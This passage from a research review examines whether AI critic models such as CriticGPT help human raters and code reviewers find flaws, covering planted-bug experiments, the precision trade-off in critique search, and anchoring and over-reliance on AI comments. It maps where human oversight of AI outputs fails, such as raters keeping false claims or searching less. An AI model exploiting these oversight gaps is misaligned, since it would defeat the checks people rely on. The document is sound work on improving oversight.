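| 8 | 6.26 ± 0.27 | 1.31 ± 0.08 |

Raters who saw eight critiques recorded 77% more critiques than raters who saw none, in the same amount of time. Raters who saw four achieved more than half of that gain and may have taken slightly less time.

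This is still not a time-matched control, because all the raters decided for themselves when to stop. Those without help evidently stopped too soon. In the main experiment, they missed 73% of the planted errors despite instructions to be nearly exhaustive. Many probably never read the whole text. The passages had 2,048 to 3,840 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. Reading them once at 240 words a minute takes 6 to 12 minutes, and OpenAI puts the whole task at only about 10 minutes.

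The critic model, by contrast, processed the entire passage every time, so some of its advantage may come from covering text that the raters skipped. Pang and colleagues' readers did far better on similar material when they read it in full. A control group that had to read the whole passage and spend, say, 15 minutes on each summary might find many of the planted errors without any help. If it did, critiques would still save raters about nine minutes per summary, but there would be less reason to expect them to help with outputs that people can't judge even after a full reading.

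To save raters time, Saunders and colleagues retrained the model to support its critiques with quotations and added buttons that scrolled to the right place in the text. This saved raters a little under a minute but did not help them find more flaws. As a simple control, they also tested highlighting the longest strings of words that the critique and the text had in common. This saved almost as much time, so most of the benefit did not require a model that could choose quotations.

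### When raters compare two answers

RLHF usually asks raters which of two answers is better, without asking them to list flaws. Saunders and colleagues tried this task first and report the results briefly in an appendix. They treated the combined verdict of five unassisted raters as correct and measured whether critiques brought a single rater closer to it. Human-written critiques produced a statistically significant improvement, while the improvement from model-written critiques was small and within the noise. Raters made comparisons faster with critiques, but the team abandoned this design because it needed much more labelling to show an effect.

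The effect is harder to detect when raters choose between two answers, because those who miss the error can still guess correctly. Suppose one answer has a planted error and the other is sound. Raters who find the error choose the sound answer, and the rest guess. If 27% find the error, 63.5% choose correctly. If 45% find it, 72.5% do. An 18-point gain in the share who find the error therefore produces only a 9-point gain in correct choices. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about 110 verdicts per group when measuring the share who find the error, but about 420 when measuring correct choices.

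The gain may be smaller still when raters compare answers in practice. If both answers have the same flaw, finding it does not help the rater choose, and a minor flaw may not outweigh other differences. Critiques can also reverse a correct choice if the critic finds a small flaw in the better answer and misses a large one in the worse answer. Raters also have to act on what they find. In one published example, a rater with help accepted a correct critique, marked the error as critical, and still gave the summary 7 out of 7. This may have been a slip, but preference data passes only the final verdict to the reward model.

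The reference verdicts are another problem, because they came from a group of unaided raters. If five raters each have a 27% chance of finding an error and work independently, a majority of them will find it only 13% of the time, so a rater who finds it thanks to a critique may count as wrong. This cannot be the whole explanation, since human-written critiques improved accuracy measured against the same verdicts. But human critics may also point out what other people tend to notice, which would bring a rater closer to the majority whether or not the majority is right.

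The simplest explanation is that the model's critiques were not good enough, since raters found them helpful less often than human-written ones. Better critics might do more, so the result doesn't show that model-written critiques are useless for preference ratings. But the gain in finding planted errors can't be taken as evidence of a gain in preference data. Without critiques, two raters agreed on only about 75% of answer comparisons, so a small improvement in individual verdicts could be worthwhile but hard to measure.

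### Later studies of reading, essays and translation

Newer experiments have not clearly reproduced the gain. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the closest. In it, 32 people with bachelor's degrees answered multiple-choice questions in English reading comprehension and mathematics that were too hard for most of them. Depending on the condition, participants worked alone, saw two AI answers with their reasoning, or also saw two AI critiques of those answers. A final condition added critiques of the critiques. The AI was either a small or a large version of Qwen2.5, and each task had 64 questions.

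| Human accuracy | Alone | With AI answers | With critiques added | With critiques of critiques added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, small model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, large model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| Mathematics, small model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, large model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |

Wen and colleagues find these results promising because in 10 of the 12 conditions with AI material, people were more accurate than the AI output they were judging. But measuring the effect of critiques requires comparing people who saw them with people who saw only the AI answers. Across all four rows, critiques raised the number of correct responses from 159 to 165 out of 256, a difference that could easily be chance. With critiques of critiques added, the number was 164. Most of the improvement came from seeing the AI's answers.

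Participants also became more confident than their accuracy justified. In mathematics with the small model, critiques raised their average confidence from 2.6 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, though they got only two more questions right. If a rating system gives more weight to confident verdicts, critiques could increase the weight it gives to wrong ones.

The same study also tested human-written critiques of human answers, on five easier tasks. Accuracy rose on all five, by an average of 4.6 percentage points, and people also worked faster on four of them. Unlike Saunders and colleagues, the team also compared critiques with a majority vote among people who had judged the answers without them, using enough votes to match the total effort. Critiques beat the majority vote by an average of only 1.6 points. Much of their benefit may therefore come from having any second opinion, although a model's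 critiques cost far less than another person's time.

Essay grading is closer to what raters do, since it ends in a score. In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2024), 10 student teachers and 5 experienced teachers graded 50 English essays by Chinese high school students. They first graded alone, then saw an AI system's scores, confidence and written explanations, and could change their own scores. The researchers measured agreement with the gold scores using a statistic that penalizes larger disagreements more heavily. A value of 1 means identical scores, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

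The student teachers improved from 0.53 to 0.66, a statistically significant gain. The experienced teachers improved from 0.71 to 0.77, which was not significant with so few people. Every grader got help on the second look at an essay, with no unaided group for comparison. The help included a score, so graders could improve by copying it without reading the explanation. The AI system alone reached 0.73, so using its scores directly would have been more accurate than having the student teachers revise theirs. On the essays where the system was least confident, however, both groups of graders did better than its explanation-writing component.

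In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue that trusting the model should be a standard baseline for any aid. They ran two studies in which people judged a model's answers, knowing that it was usually but not always correct. None of the simple forms of help they tested had an overall advantage. In one study, arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong, so an aid can help people with the model's errors without improving their overall accuracy. They also reanalysed data from more optimistic earlier work and concluded that the human judges had probably benefited from knowing things that the models did not, an advantage that will shrink as models learn more.

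The evidence on saving time is more favourable. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), raters marked the errors in translations and then scored each translation. An AI system marked likely errors beforehand, which is less help than a critique because a mark shows where an error might be but not what is wrong. With these marks, the time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, with no loss of quality and little sign that raters simply followed the AI. But time per error can fall without shortening the whole job. In the earlier round of Saunders and colleagues' project, eight critiques cut the time per recorded critique from 8.5 to 4.8 minutes, while the time per summary stayed the same.

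Zouhar and colleagues found that they could save almost another 25% of the budget by skipping translations that the AI considered likely to be correct. This may be sensible for evaluating translation systems, where the average score matters most. It is riskier for training data, because no human would check the translations whose errors the AI had missed.

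## Training and testing a critic model for code

Saunders and colleagues' critic learned mainly by imitating critiques written by contractors. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, used RLHF to train a critic called CriticGPT. It reads a question and ChatGPT's answer in Python code, then writes comments, each about a passage quoted from the answer.

### Planting bugs and ranking critiques

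The training material came from the prompts and answers OpenAI was already collecting to train ChatGPT. The team selected answers that were at least half Python and kept only the largest block of code from each. Contractors then inserted subtle bugs into much of this code, a step the team calls tampering. The contractors also explained each bug in writing, as if they had just caught it in a code review.

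To keep out easy bugs, contractors ran a critic on the tampered code three times and checked that it missed the bug at least once. This requirement is mild, since a bug that the critic catches 70% of the time still has a 66% chance of passing, and the team did not strictly enforce it. Even so, the team found that the check made the bugs noticeably subtler. They updated the critic twice during the project, so contractors wrote many of the bugs to get past ChatGPT and many others to get past an early CriticGPT.

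The same contractor then compared four critiques of the tampered code, three by models and one made from the contractor's own explanation. A form asked for scores from 1 to 7 on whether each critique

- pointed out the inserted bug,
- missed any severe problem,
- contained a nitpick (a trivial complaint),
- contained a spurious flaw,
- was concise, and
- was good overall compared with the other three.

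Contractors usually rated their own explanations more generously than independent raters did, though they sometimes found a model's critique more helpful.

A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings. The team then used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same pretrained model, and CriticGPT's fine-tuning took less computing power. McAleese and colleagues describe tampered code as the large majority of the training data, but their token counts imply about 7,300 tampered answers and 5,700 unmodified ones, with three or four model-written critiques of each.

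### Why ordinary answers were not enough

Because of the tampering, contractors know about one bug in advance and have something definite to look for in each critique. The team could instead have asked them to rank critiques of ordinary ChatGPT answers, but many of those answers have no serious bug, so critiquing them gives the critic little practice in finding one. When there is a bug, a contractor who hasn't noticed it can't tell that a critique missed it. Contractors may also be unable to verify an obscure claim, and style affects which critique they prefer.

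The team's measurements support this reasoning. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques of unmodified code was better, but they agreed much more often when the code had an inserted bug and they had a description of it. Critics trained only on unmodified code were far worse at finding both inserted and natural bugs. The team suspects that the inconsistent rankings produced a poor reward model. However, GPT-4 scored these critics, and the team did not report human ratings of them.

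Tampering also has a drawback, because the critic learns which bugs contractors tend to insert. CriticGPT learned not to mention many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. On natural bugs, the version trained only with reinforcement learning could write less comprehensive critiques than ChatGPT with a suitable prompt.

To check that tampering left no obvious traces, the team trained classifiers to distinguish tampered code from good code. Small classifiers did poorly, and larger ones did better. Saunders and colleagues were concerned that a model may recognise a bad answer without being able to explain what is wrong. Conversely, critics could also identify bugs that the largest classifier missed, catching the inserted bug about 54% of the time in the tenth of cases where that classifier was most confidently wrong.

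### Searching through 28 critiques

Reinforcement learning made CriticGPT cautious, so it wrote short critiques. To make them longer without adding too many false claims, the team used a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search each time the critic reviewed an answer:

1. The program inserts the marker that opens a quotation, which forces the critic to pick a passage of code and comment on it. It samples four continuations.
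2. The reward model scores the four critiques, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program inserts another quotation marker at the end of both, so the critic has to comment on a further passage. It samples four continuations of each and again keeps the best two.
4. After four rounds, there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques. The program chooses the one with the highest value of

reward + λ × number of highlighted passages.

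The bonus λ sets the largest drop in reward the program will accept for one more comment. In this invented example, the reward falls as the critic runs out of real problems to point out.

| Passages highlighted | Reward | Total if λ = 0 | Total if λ = 0.2 | Total if λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | **1.0** | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | **1.5** | 3.1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | **3.2** |

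With no bonus, the program picks the critique with two comments. A small bonus makes it pick the one with four, and a large bonus the one with five, despite its low reward. The operator can therefore choose how aggressively the critic looks for bugs without retraining it. McAleese and colleagues tried four values of λ, which produced averages of two, three, four and five highlights. Unless they say otherwise, their results for CriticGPT use the setting that averaged four highlights. The same search also made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but it could not make them as precise as CriticGPT's.

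### What a longer list costs

A critique with more claims is more likely to identify the bug, but also more likely to include a nitpick or a spurious flaw. The team found this throughout the project, and raising λ has both effects.

CriticGPT's critique of the "/safedir" function included a correct comment about the path check and two objections that McAleese and colleagues acknowledge were overstated. The first was that the function opens files only for reading, although the task had not asked for anything else. The second was that the function prints error messages that might reveal sensitive information. A rater can dismiss the first objection by rereading the task.

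Other false claims take more work to dismiss. CriticGPT's critique of an encryption program includes a warning that the code loads the library pycryptodome under the name "Crypto" when the preferred name is "Cryptodome". The team says at least one comment in this critique is spurious but doesn't say which. It is probably this one, since "Crypto" is the library's normal name and "Cryptodome" belongs to a separate edition. A rater who has never used the library would have to look that up. The next comment, that the program throws away the tag needed to detect changes to an encrypted message, is correct and much more important.

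Nobody knows which value of λ is best for RLHF. To find out, the team would have had to collect ratings and train a model separately for each setting, which was too expensive.

OpenAI later chose a cautious setting for a code reviewer meant for everyday use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that CriticGPT was not suitable for deployment and that its successor puts precision before the number of bugs caught. They want comments that maximise

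P(correct) × S − V − P(incorrect) × F,

where S is the cost that a correct comment saves, V is the cost of checking the comment and F is the damage from a false alarm. It follows that a comment is worth showing if its chance of being correct is above (V + F) / (S + F). Suppose that checking takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment about a bug that would cost 60 minutes is then worth showing if it has at least a 21% chance of being correct. If the bug would cost only 10 minutes, the comment needs a 75% chance.

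Trębacz and colleagues prefer fewer false alarms in comments for developers, but they accept more false alarms to catch more mistakes in automatic checks that score code during training. Human raters who work with a critic fall between these cases because they have to spend time on every comment, as developers do, but their verdicts become training data.

A better critic can catch more critical issues while raising fewer false alarms, as GPT-5 did when Trębacz and colleagues let it explore the whole codebase and run code. According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), experienced engineers judged comments from GPT-5-Codex, a version with special training in code review, less likely to be incorrect or unimportant than those from GPT-5.

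But any given critic still faces the trade-off. In *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini to compare a reviewer that reads a code change once with one that goes back to look for missed bugs. They found that pushing a reviewer to find more bugs also produced more noise.

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured the trade-off between catching bugs and flagging correct code on 260 short Python functions. All of them had passed the tests that the AI reviewer could see, but 110 failed hidden tests and the other 150 passed. A single reading caught 10.7% of the faulty functions. When any one of eight readings was enough to flag a function, the reviewer caught 30.0% of the faulty functions and flagged 16.0% of the correct ones. Twenty readings by three families of models caught 48.2% of the faulty functions and flagged 36.0% of the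 correct ones. From eight readings to twenty, the hit rate minus the false alarm rate fell slightly, from 14.0 to 12.2 percentage points.

The choice of which comments count as flags can reverse a comparison between two critics. Dong also tested a stronger model, with different sampling settings. When only blocking comments counted, its catch rate for faulty functions was 26.4 percentage points lower than the original reviewer's. When any comment counted, it caught 59.1% of the faulty functions and the original reviewer caught 34.5%, but it also flagged 34.0% of the correct functions, compared with 19.3% for the original reviewer.

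The CriticGPT team did not measure how often a critique leads a rater to reject sound code, because both of their main test sets contain only code with known bugs. Contractors did count the spurious flaws in critiques of this faulty code. Those counts are less reliable than the counts of known bugs caught, since contractors agreed less often about whether a flaw was spurious. A false claim that sounded right to the contractor checking it would not be counted as spurious.

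### Critics and contractors on the same code

For comparison, experienced contractors from the pool that trained ChatGPT reviewed the same code as the critics and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each example. Other contractors then compared critiques four at a time without knowing who or what had written them. They saw a description of the known bug and never judged their own work. One test set had inserted bugs, and the other had natural bugs that a rater had already caught in ChatGPT's answers.

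On inserted bugs, both CriticGPT and ChatGPT caught substantially more than the contractors did, and the judges preferred model-written critiques more than 80% of the time. ChatGPT's result shows that special training was not necessary to beat these contractors. The choice of bugs doesn't explain the result, since the contractors who inserted them had looked for bugs that a critic sometimes missed and hadn't checked whether people missed them too.

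The team thinks the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and secondarily because they didn't know particular libraries and some bugs were very hard. A longer list catches more bugs, so the contractors might have closed part of the gap by listing more suspected bugs, though they would probably also have made more false claims. The team also believes some people could outperform these critics.

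On natural bugs, the preferences were weaker.

| Comparison on natural bugs | Preferred the first | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT or a contractor alone | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| A contractor with CriticGPT or a contractor alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT or ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

The usual 95% intervals would be almost twice as wide, but all three would still exclude 50%. The percentages measure how often judges preferred a critique, not how many bugs it caught. OpenAI's announcement claims that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time", which means only that another contractor preferred their reviews that often. The announcement and the paper's abstract both give a figure of 63%, but the announcement compares CriticGPT with ChatGPT, while the abstract compares model-written critiques with human ones.

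The team trained critics of several sizes to separate the effect of training from that of size. Larger models missed fewer inserted bugs. Extending the trend for ChatGPT, the team estimates that matching CriticGPT by scale alone would take about 30 times as much computing power in pretraining. This estimate, which they call a naive extrapolation, is for CriticGPT without the search step and for inserted bugs, the kind it was trained on. It does not extend to natural bugs, where CriticGPT without the search could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT.

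Critic training also seems to help with natural bugs. ChatGPT had received much more training than CriticGPT, so the team also tested a version of ChatGPT trained with about as much data and computing power as CriticGPT. Even without the search, CriticGPT was more comprehensive and more precise than this version. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), which involved no human participants, reports that small trained critics raised six coding agents' solve rates by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points, and that untrained critics helped less.

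The natural bugs in the CriticGPT evaluation were ones that people had already caught, so they can't show whether critics find what people miss. However, CriticGPT also found problems in answers that raters had called flawless. The code was also short, with answers in the training data averaging 300 to 400 tokens. The critic was given one block of code at a time and could not open other files.

Newer tests use much larger pieces of code. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers that can explore a whole project. They collected 1,000 past changes to open-source software, each containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. The median change was 189 lines. The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, named the bug in one of its top five comments 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6, a model from five months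 earlier.

No human reviewers took part for comparison, and the way the team selected the bugs makes it hard to reconstruct a human baseline. The best AI reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the code was merged, and 64.2% of those that had escaped the original review and were found later. AI reviewers did much worse on a large company's private code, where more bugs required knowledge of the wider project. These tests count only the bugs found, so a false comment lowers a reviewer's score only if it pushes the real bug out of the top five.

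### Reviews that started with the critic's comments

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT as an aid by giving contractors a review form already filled in with its comments. The contractors could keep, edit or delete these comments and add their own. Their reviews were substantially more comprehensive than those of unaided contractors, meaning they were less likely to omit a clear and severe problem. But they were no more comprehensive than the critiques CriticGPT wrote alone.

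The contractors' main contribution was to remove false claims. Assisted reviews had fewer spurious flaws and nitpicks than CriticGPT's own critiques, though more than reviews by contractors working alone. They also had a better balance than the critic could reach at any tested value of λ, so having a person delete bad comments worked better than setting the critic to say less. But judges did not clearly prefer assisted reviews to CriticGPT's own critiques. They preferred assisted reviews to unassisted ones 60.4% of the time and CriticGPT's critiques to unassisted reviews 62.8% of the time, a difference within the margin of error.

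The assisted reviews contained more spurious flaws than the unassisted ones, so the contractors must have kept some of the critic's false claims. OpenAI acknowledges that contractors sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing such claims, but it does not say how often.

Contractors often kept the critic's comments unchanged but also often deleted them, so they were not just approving the whole list. They edited comments less often and rarely added new ones. They may have added so few because the critic had missed little, or because they had stopped looking for problems themselves.

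The second explanation is plausible because the contractors started from a pre-filled form. It looked complete from the start, and its comments directed them to the passages the critic had quoted. They could keep a comment with no effort, but to add one they had to search the rest of the code and write up what they found. They also did not have to write down their own view first, a step that reduced over-reliance among people under time pressure in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment.

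The worked model of an assisted rater shows what equal comprehensiveness could mean. If the critic catches a share r of the bugs, raters accept true comments at rate a and find the bugs that the critic missed at rate u, then the assisted rater catches as many bugs as the critic alone when

u = r(1 − a) / (1 − r).

Suppose that the critic catches 75% of the bugs and contractors keep 95% of its correct comments. They can make up for the correct comments they delete by finding just 15% of the bugs the critic missed. If they would have found 30% of those missed bugs without help, anchoring has halved the share they find. Detecting this loss requires comparing how often assisted and unassisted reviewers catch bugs that the critic missed. McAleese and colleagues do not report this comparison. Later experiments track where code reviewers look.

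The study also has no time-matched control. The team reports that contractors without help made fewer comments despite the long reviews, but it doesn't give separate times for assisted and unassisted work. The study therefore can't show what unassisted contractors would have found if told to list, say, four possible problems before finishing.

### Better reviews and correct verdicts

In RLHF, a rater has to use the flaws found in a review to reach a verdict. McAleese and colleagues tested raters' verdicts directly on programming competition problems, where a set of tests determines whether a solution is correct. They sampled many solutions from ChatGPT and, for each problem, paired a correct one with a faulty one. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose the correct solution and could not run the code. Some worked without help, and others saw a critique of each solution.

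The critiques made no significant difference to the contractors' accuracy, which fell steeply as the problems got harder and so had plenty of room to improve. The team suspects that it had used far more computing power to find the solutions than to criticise them, so the critic could not spot the remaining bugs. The critic was an early version without the search step, and it wrote only one critique per solution. Lucky guesses may also have hidden part of any gain, as they may have in Saunders and colleagues' comparison task, where model-written critiques had no clear effect either.

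McAleese and colleagues also did not train a model on ratings made with CriticGPT's help. They assume that data from contractors who catch more bugs will produce a better model. They think the ideal test would be to train one code-writing model on assisted ratings and another on unassisted ratings, then compare the code, but they considered it too expensive. They have not released their dataset, so other researchers cannot run that test on the same examples.

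## Experiments with professional code reviewers

The CriticGPT study left open how a critic's comments affect reviewers' time and attention. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with 29 developers, recording the time they spent and the location of every comment. All but one were professional developers at the time, and the group had been programming for an average of 11 years.

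### GPT-4's review and an ideal one

The team used six small programs, such as a stopwatch and a to-do list, each in a Java and a Python version. The 12 versions ranged from 75 to 528 lines of code. The team planted 48 issues in them, avoiding very obvious ones such as bugs that crash the program. About 14 of the planted issues were functional bugs, and the rest made the code harder to maintain, for instance through duplicated code or documentation that didn't match the code.

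The team asked each developer to review three programs, each under a different condition:

- with no automated review,
- starting from a review by GPT-4, prompted to give "a detailed code review", or
- starting from an ideal review that named every planted issue.

The researchers wrote the ideal reviews, had ChatGPT rephrase them, and told the developers that the reviews were automatically generated. Developers could run the programs and their tests. They could keep, edit or delete the comments in the review they started from and add their own. The team analysed 72 reviews, 24 for each condition.

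| Average per review | No automated review | GPT-4's review | Ideal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review supplied | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that developers kept | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Minutes spent | 42 (median 37) | 56 (median 42) | 57 (median 50) |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

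Tufano and colleagues report that developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised, on average. The counts in the table give only 81%, but both figures could be right if developers kept a larger share of short lists than of long ones. Keeping an issue created no further work for the developers, because nobody had to change the code afterwards. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that developers in 300 open-source projects adopted only 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI agents.

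With GPT-4's reviews, developers reported about 50% more issues but found no more of the planted ones. Two other developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the other issues that unaided developers found averaged 1.8, and the other issues that GPT-4 raised averaged 1.6. Tufano and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's reviews helped developers report more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones. GPT-4 missed some serious bugs, including one in a number converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

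With so few reviews, the experiment could have missed a moderate gain. In the team's regression, the odds of finding a planted issue were almost identical with and without GPT-4's review. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio from about 0.5 to 2.0. If unaided developers find 50% of the issues, the rate with GPT-4's review could be between 33% and 66%. The rise from 27% to 45% that Saunders and colleagues found on summaries corresponds to an odds ratio of 2.2, just outside this interval. The true interval is probably wider, because the results for all the issues in a review depend on the same developer.

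### The cost of checking a perfect critique

If the team had tested only GPT-4's reviews, they would have found it hard to tell why the reviews saved no time. The developers might have lost time on trivial comments and on looking for issues that GPT-4 had missed, or checking any list of comments might take as long as writing one. The ideal condition helps distinguish between these explanations, because an ideal review has no trivial or false comments and misses none of the planted issues.

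Even the ideal review did not save time. Developers who started from it spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes for developers who wrote everything themselves. Their total time was also longer. None of the differences in time were statistically significant, and the team discarded 13 of the 72 measurements as faulty, so the results don't prove that critiques slow developers down. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) also found that code changes took longer to close at a company that adopted an AI reviewer.

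The developers spent some of the time searching for more issues. They did not know that the ideal review covered every planted issue, and they added an average of 5.6 issues of their own. They might have stopped earlier if they had learned from experience that the tool was reliable. Tufano and colleagues therefore call for longer studies in which developers have time to form an opinion of the tool.

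The ideal condition also can't show how carefully developers checked the comments. They correctly kept nearly all of them, but someone who trusted the list blindly would have done the same. Adding a few comments about nonexistent flaws to the ideal review would have distinguished developers who checked carefully from those who trusted the list.

### How comments direct attention

Developers who started from an automated review mostly commented on the lines it had mentioned. Individual reviews covered about the same number of lines in all three conditions, but unaided developers differed more from one another in which lines they chose. Their 24 reviews covered 484 distinct lines in total, compared with 371 for the reviews that started from GPT-4's comments and 407 for those that started from the ideal ones. On one Java program, three unaided developers raised eight issues in places that only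 one of them mentioned, while three developers with GPT-4's review raised three such issues.

A group can catch more flaws than one person partly because its members look in different places. If several raters start from the same critique, they are more likely to miss the same flaws, so a majority vote among them will correct fewer mistakes.

The results also suggest that developers who saw GPT-4's review found few further flaws themselves. GPT-4 named 42% of the planted issues on average, and developers who saw its review reported 50%. If they kept all the issues GPT-4 named, they found only about one in seven of those it missed. Had they found half of those, as unaided developers did for the planted issues as a whole, they would have reached 71%. The estimate is crude because it combines an average with a median.

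Anchoring would explain this low rate, and Tufano and colleagues believe seeing the review first biased the developers. But GPT-4 may have identified the issues that were easiest to find, in which case developers would have missed many of the others even without the review.

Reviewers' attention is easy to shift even without a critique. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment with 106 practitioners and students in which changing the order of the files affected which bugs people found. They were more likely to find bugs in the files they inspected first.

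### One comment as a reminder

Visible comments can also widen a reviewer's search. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, had 85 developers and students review a short piece of Java code online. Each piece contained three bugs, two of one type and one of another. About half saw a comment, presented as a previous reviewer's, that pointed out one of the two similar bugs. The researchers expected this group to find the second similar bug more often but to overlook the different one.

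In one piece of code, the comment was about a missing check for "null", the value Java uses when there is no object. Using null as if it were an object can crash a program, but reviewers often assume that another part of the program has already checked for it. In the other piece, the comment was about a corner case, an unusual input for which the code returns the wrong result. Reviewers normally look for such bugs.

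| Bug to find | With the comment | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Second missing null check | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Different bug in the same code | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Second corner-case bug | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Different bug in the same code | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

The comment clearly helped people find the second missing null check. None of the other differences were statistically significant. Spadini and colleagues conclude that a comment can remind reviewers of a type of bug they would otherwise overlook, and that it does not distract them from other types.

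There is strong evidence that comments work as reminders, but weaker evidence that they do not distract. In both pieces of code, fewer people found the bug unlike the one in the comment when they had seen the comment. Across both, 63% found it with the comment and 71% without. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from a loss of about 29 percentage points to a gain of 11, so the experiment can't rule out a substantial loss. Spadini and colleagues argue that a larger sample would probably reveal only a trivial effect, but a drop from 82% to 67%, as in the first piece of code, would matter if it were real.

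The comment in this experiment differed from GPT-4's reviews in ways that may explain the two experiments' different results. It pointed out one bug and clearly left the rest of the code for the participant to review, whereas a list of nine issues can look like a finished review. It also named a type of bug that participants could look for elsewhere, just as a critique of the "/safedir" function might prompt a rater to check the program's other path tests. Neither experiment varied the number of comments, so this explanation is a guess.

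### Wrong suggestions and labels

The comments in Spadini and colleagues' study were correct, as were those in Tufano and colleagues' ideal reviews. In *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a suggestion may be wrong. Their 385 participants reviewed a set of code changes and decided whether to accept a proposed revision, a concrete edit made in response to a reviewer's comment. Developers can accept such an edit with a single action on platforms such as GitHub. The code was either simple or complex, and a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI.

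Participants accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. In the worked model of an assisted rater, this corresponds to a higher value of b, the rate at which raters accept spurious flaws. Raters also have the most reason to want help with complex code. But every participant saw a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have judged the complex code better without one.

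The label had no statistically supported effect on these decisions, so telling raters that a critique comes from an AI may do little to make them check it more carefully. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) reports a similar result for labels on code. Participants rated four pieces of code, and the author's job title biased their ratings, but a statement that the author had used AI did not. Yet most of the 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they initially trusted AI-written code changes less than human-written ones.

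Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, apart from the faults that the team added, but some sections were labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool. The label did not change how participants read the code, but they looked at labelled sections for longer, by up to 60% for one complex section of 25 lines.

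The distance participants' eyes jumped between fixations did not change. Shorter jumps indicate closer reading, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that participants spent more time on labelled code but did not read it more thoroughly, although many said they had. Part of the extra time may have gone to the label, which was highlighted and included the prompt supposedly used to produce the code. Fourteen participants used this prompt in their review. The team did not measure how many faults participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

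Longer explanations can increase trust without increasing agreement. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people, about half of them developers, an AI's recommendations to accept or reject short code changes. Some recommendations came with no reasons, some with a list of reasons, and some with the list plus detailed explanations attached to particular pieces of code. Average trust rose with each level of explanation, from 3.41 to 3.77 to 3.99 out of 5, but agreement with the AI was highest, at 89%, when people saw only the list of reasons.

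Gao and colleagues suggest that detailed explanations may lead people to question the AI more. However, a shuffling error distributed the tasks unevenly across the three conditions, and the experiment had no unassisted group. In addition, a high rate of agreement with the AI is good only when the AI is right.

### Why CriticGPT helped more than GPT-4's reviews

CriticGPT made contractors' reviews more comprehensive, while GPT-4's reviews did not help the developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment find more planted issues. Much of the difference probably comes from how good each critic was compared with the people it helped. CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than unaided contractors did, whereas GPT-4 named 42% of the planted issues, slightly fewer than a typical developer found alone. In both experiments, assisted reviewers did about as well as the critic, and there was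 little sign that they added much to its reviews. When developers started from the ideal review, they usually reported every planted issue.

Special training can't be the whole explanation, since ChatGPT also beat the contractors in McAleese and colleagues' experiment. The size of the code may matter too. CriticGPT reviewed short blocks of code, perhaps 40 lines on average, while the programs that GPT-4 reviewed averaged about 250 lines and contained up to seven planted issues. In a longer program, a critic can miss more issues and find more minor faults to mention.

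The type of flaw also differed. CriticGPT's developers wanted it to find serious bugs, whereas about 70% of the issues Tufano and colleagues planted affected maintainability. People can reasonably disagree about whether an overly long function is worth a comment, and a general request for a detailed review invites many other comments on similarly debatable points. The team's regression adjusts for issue type but gives only one overall estimate of the effect of GPT-4's reviews. The reviews may have helped more with bugs than with maintainability, but 14 bugs are too few to tell.

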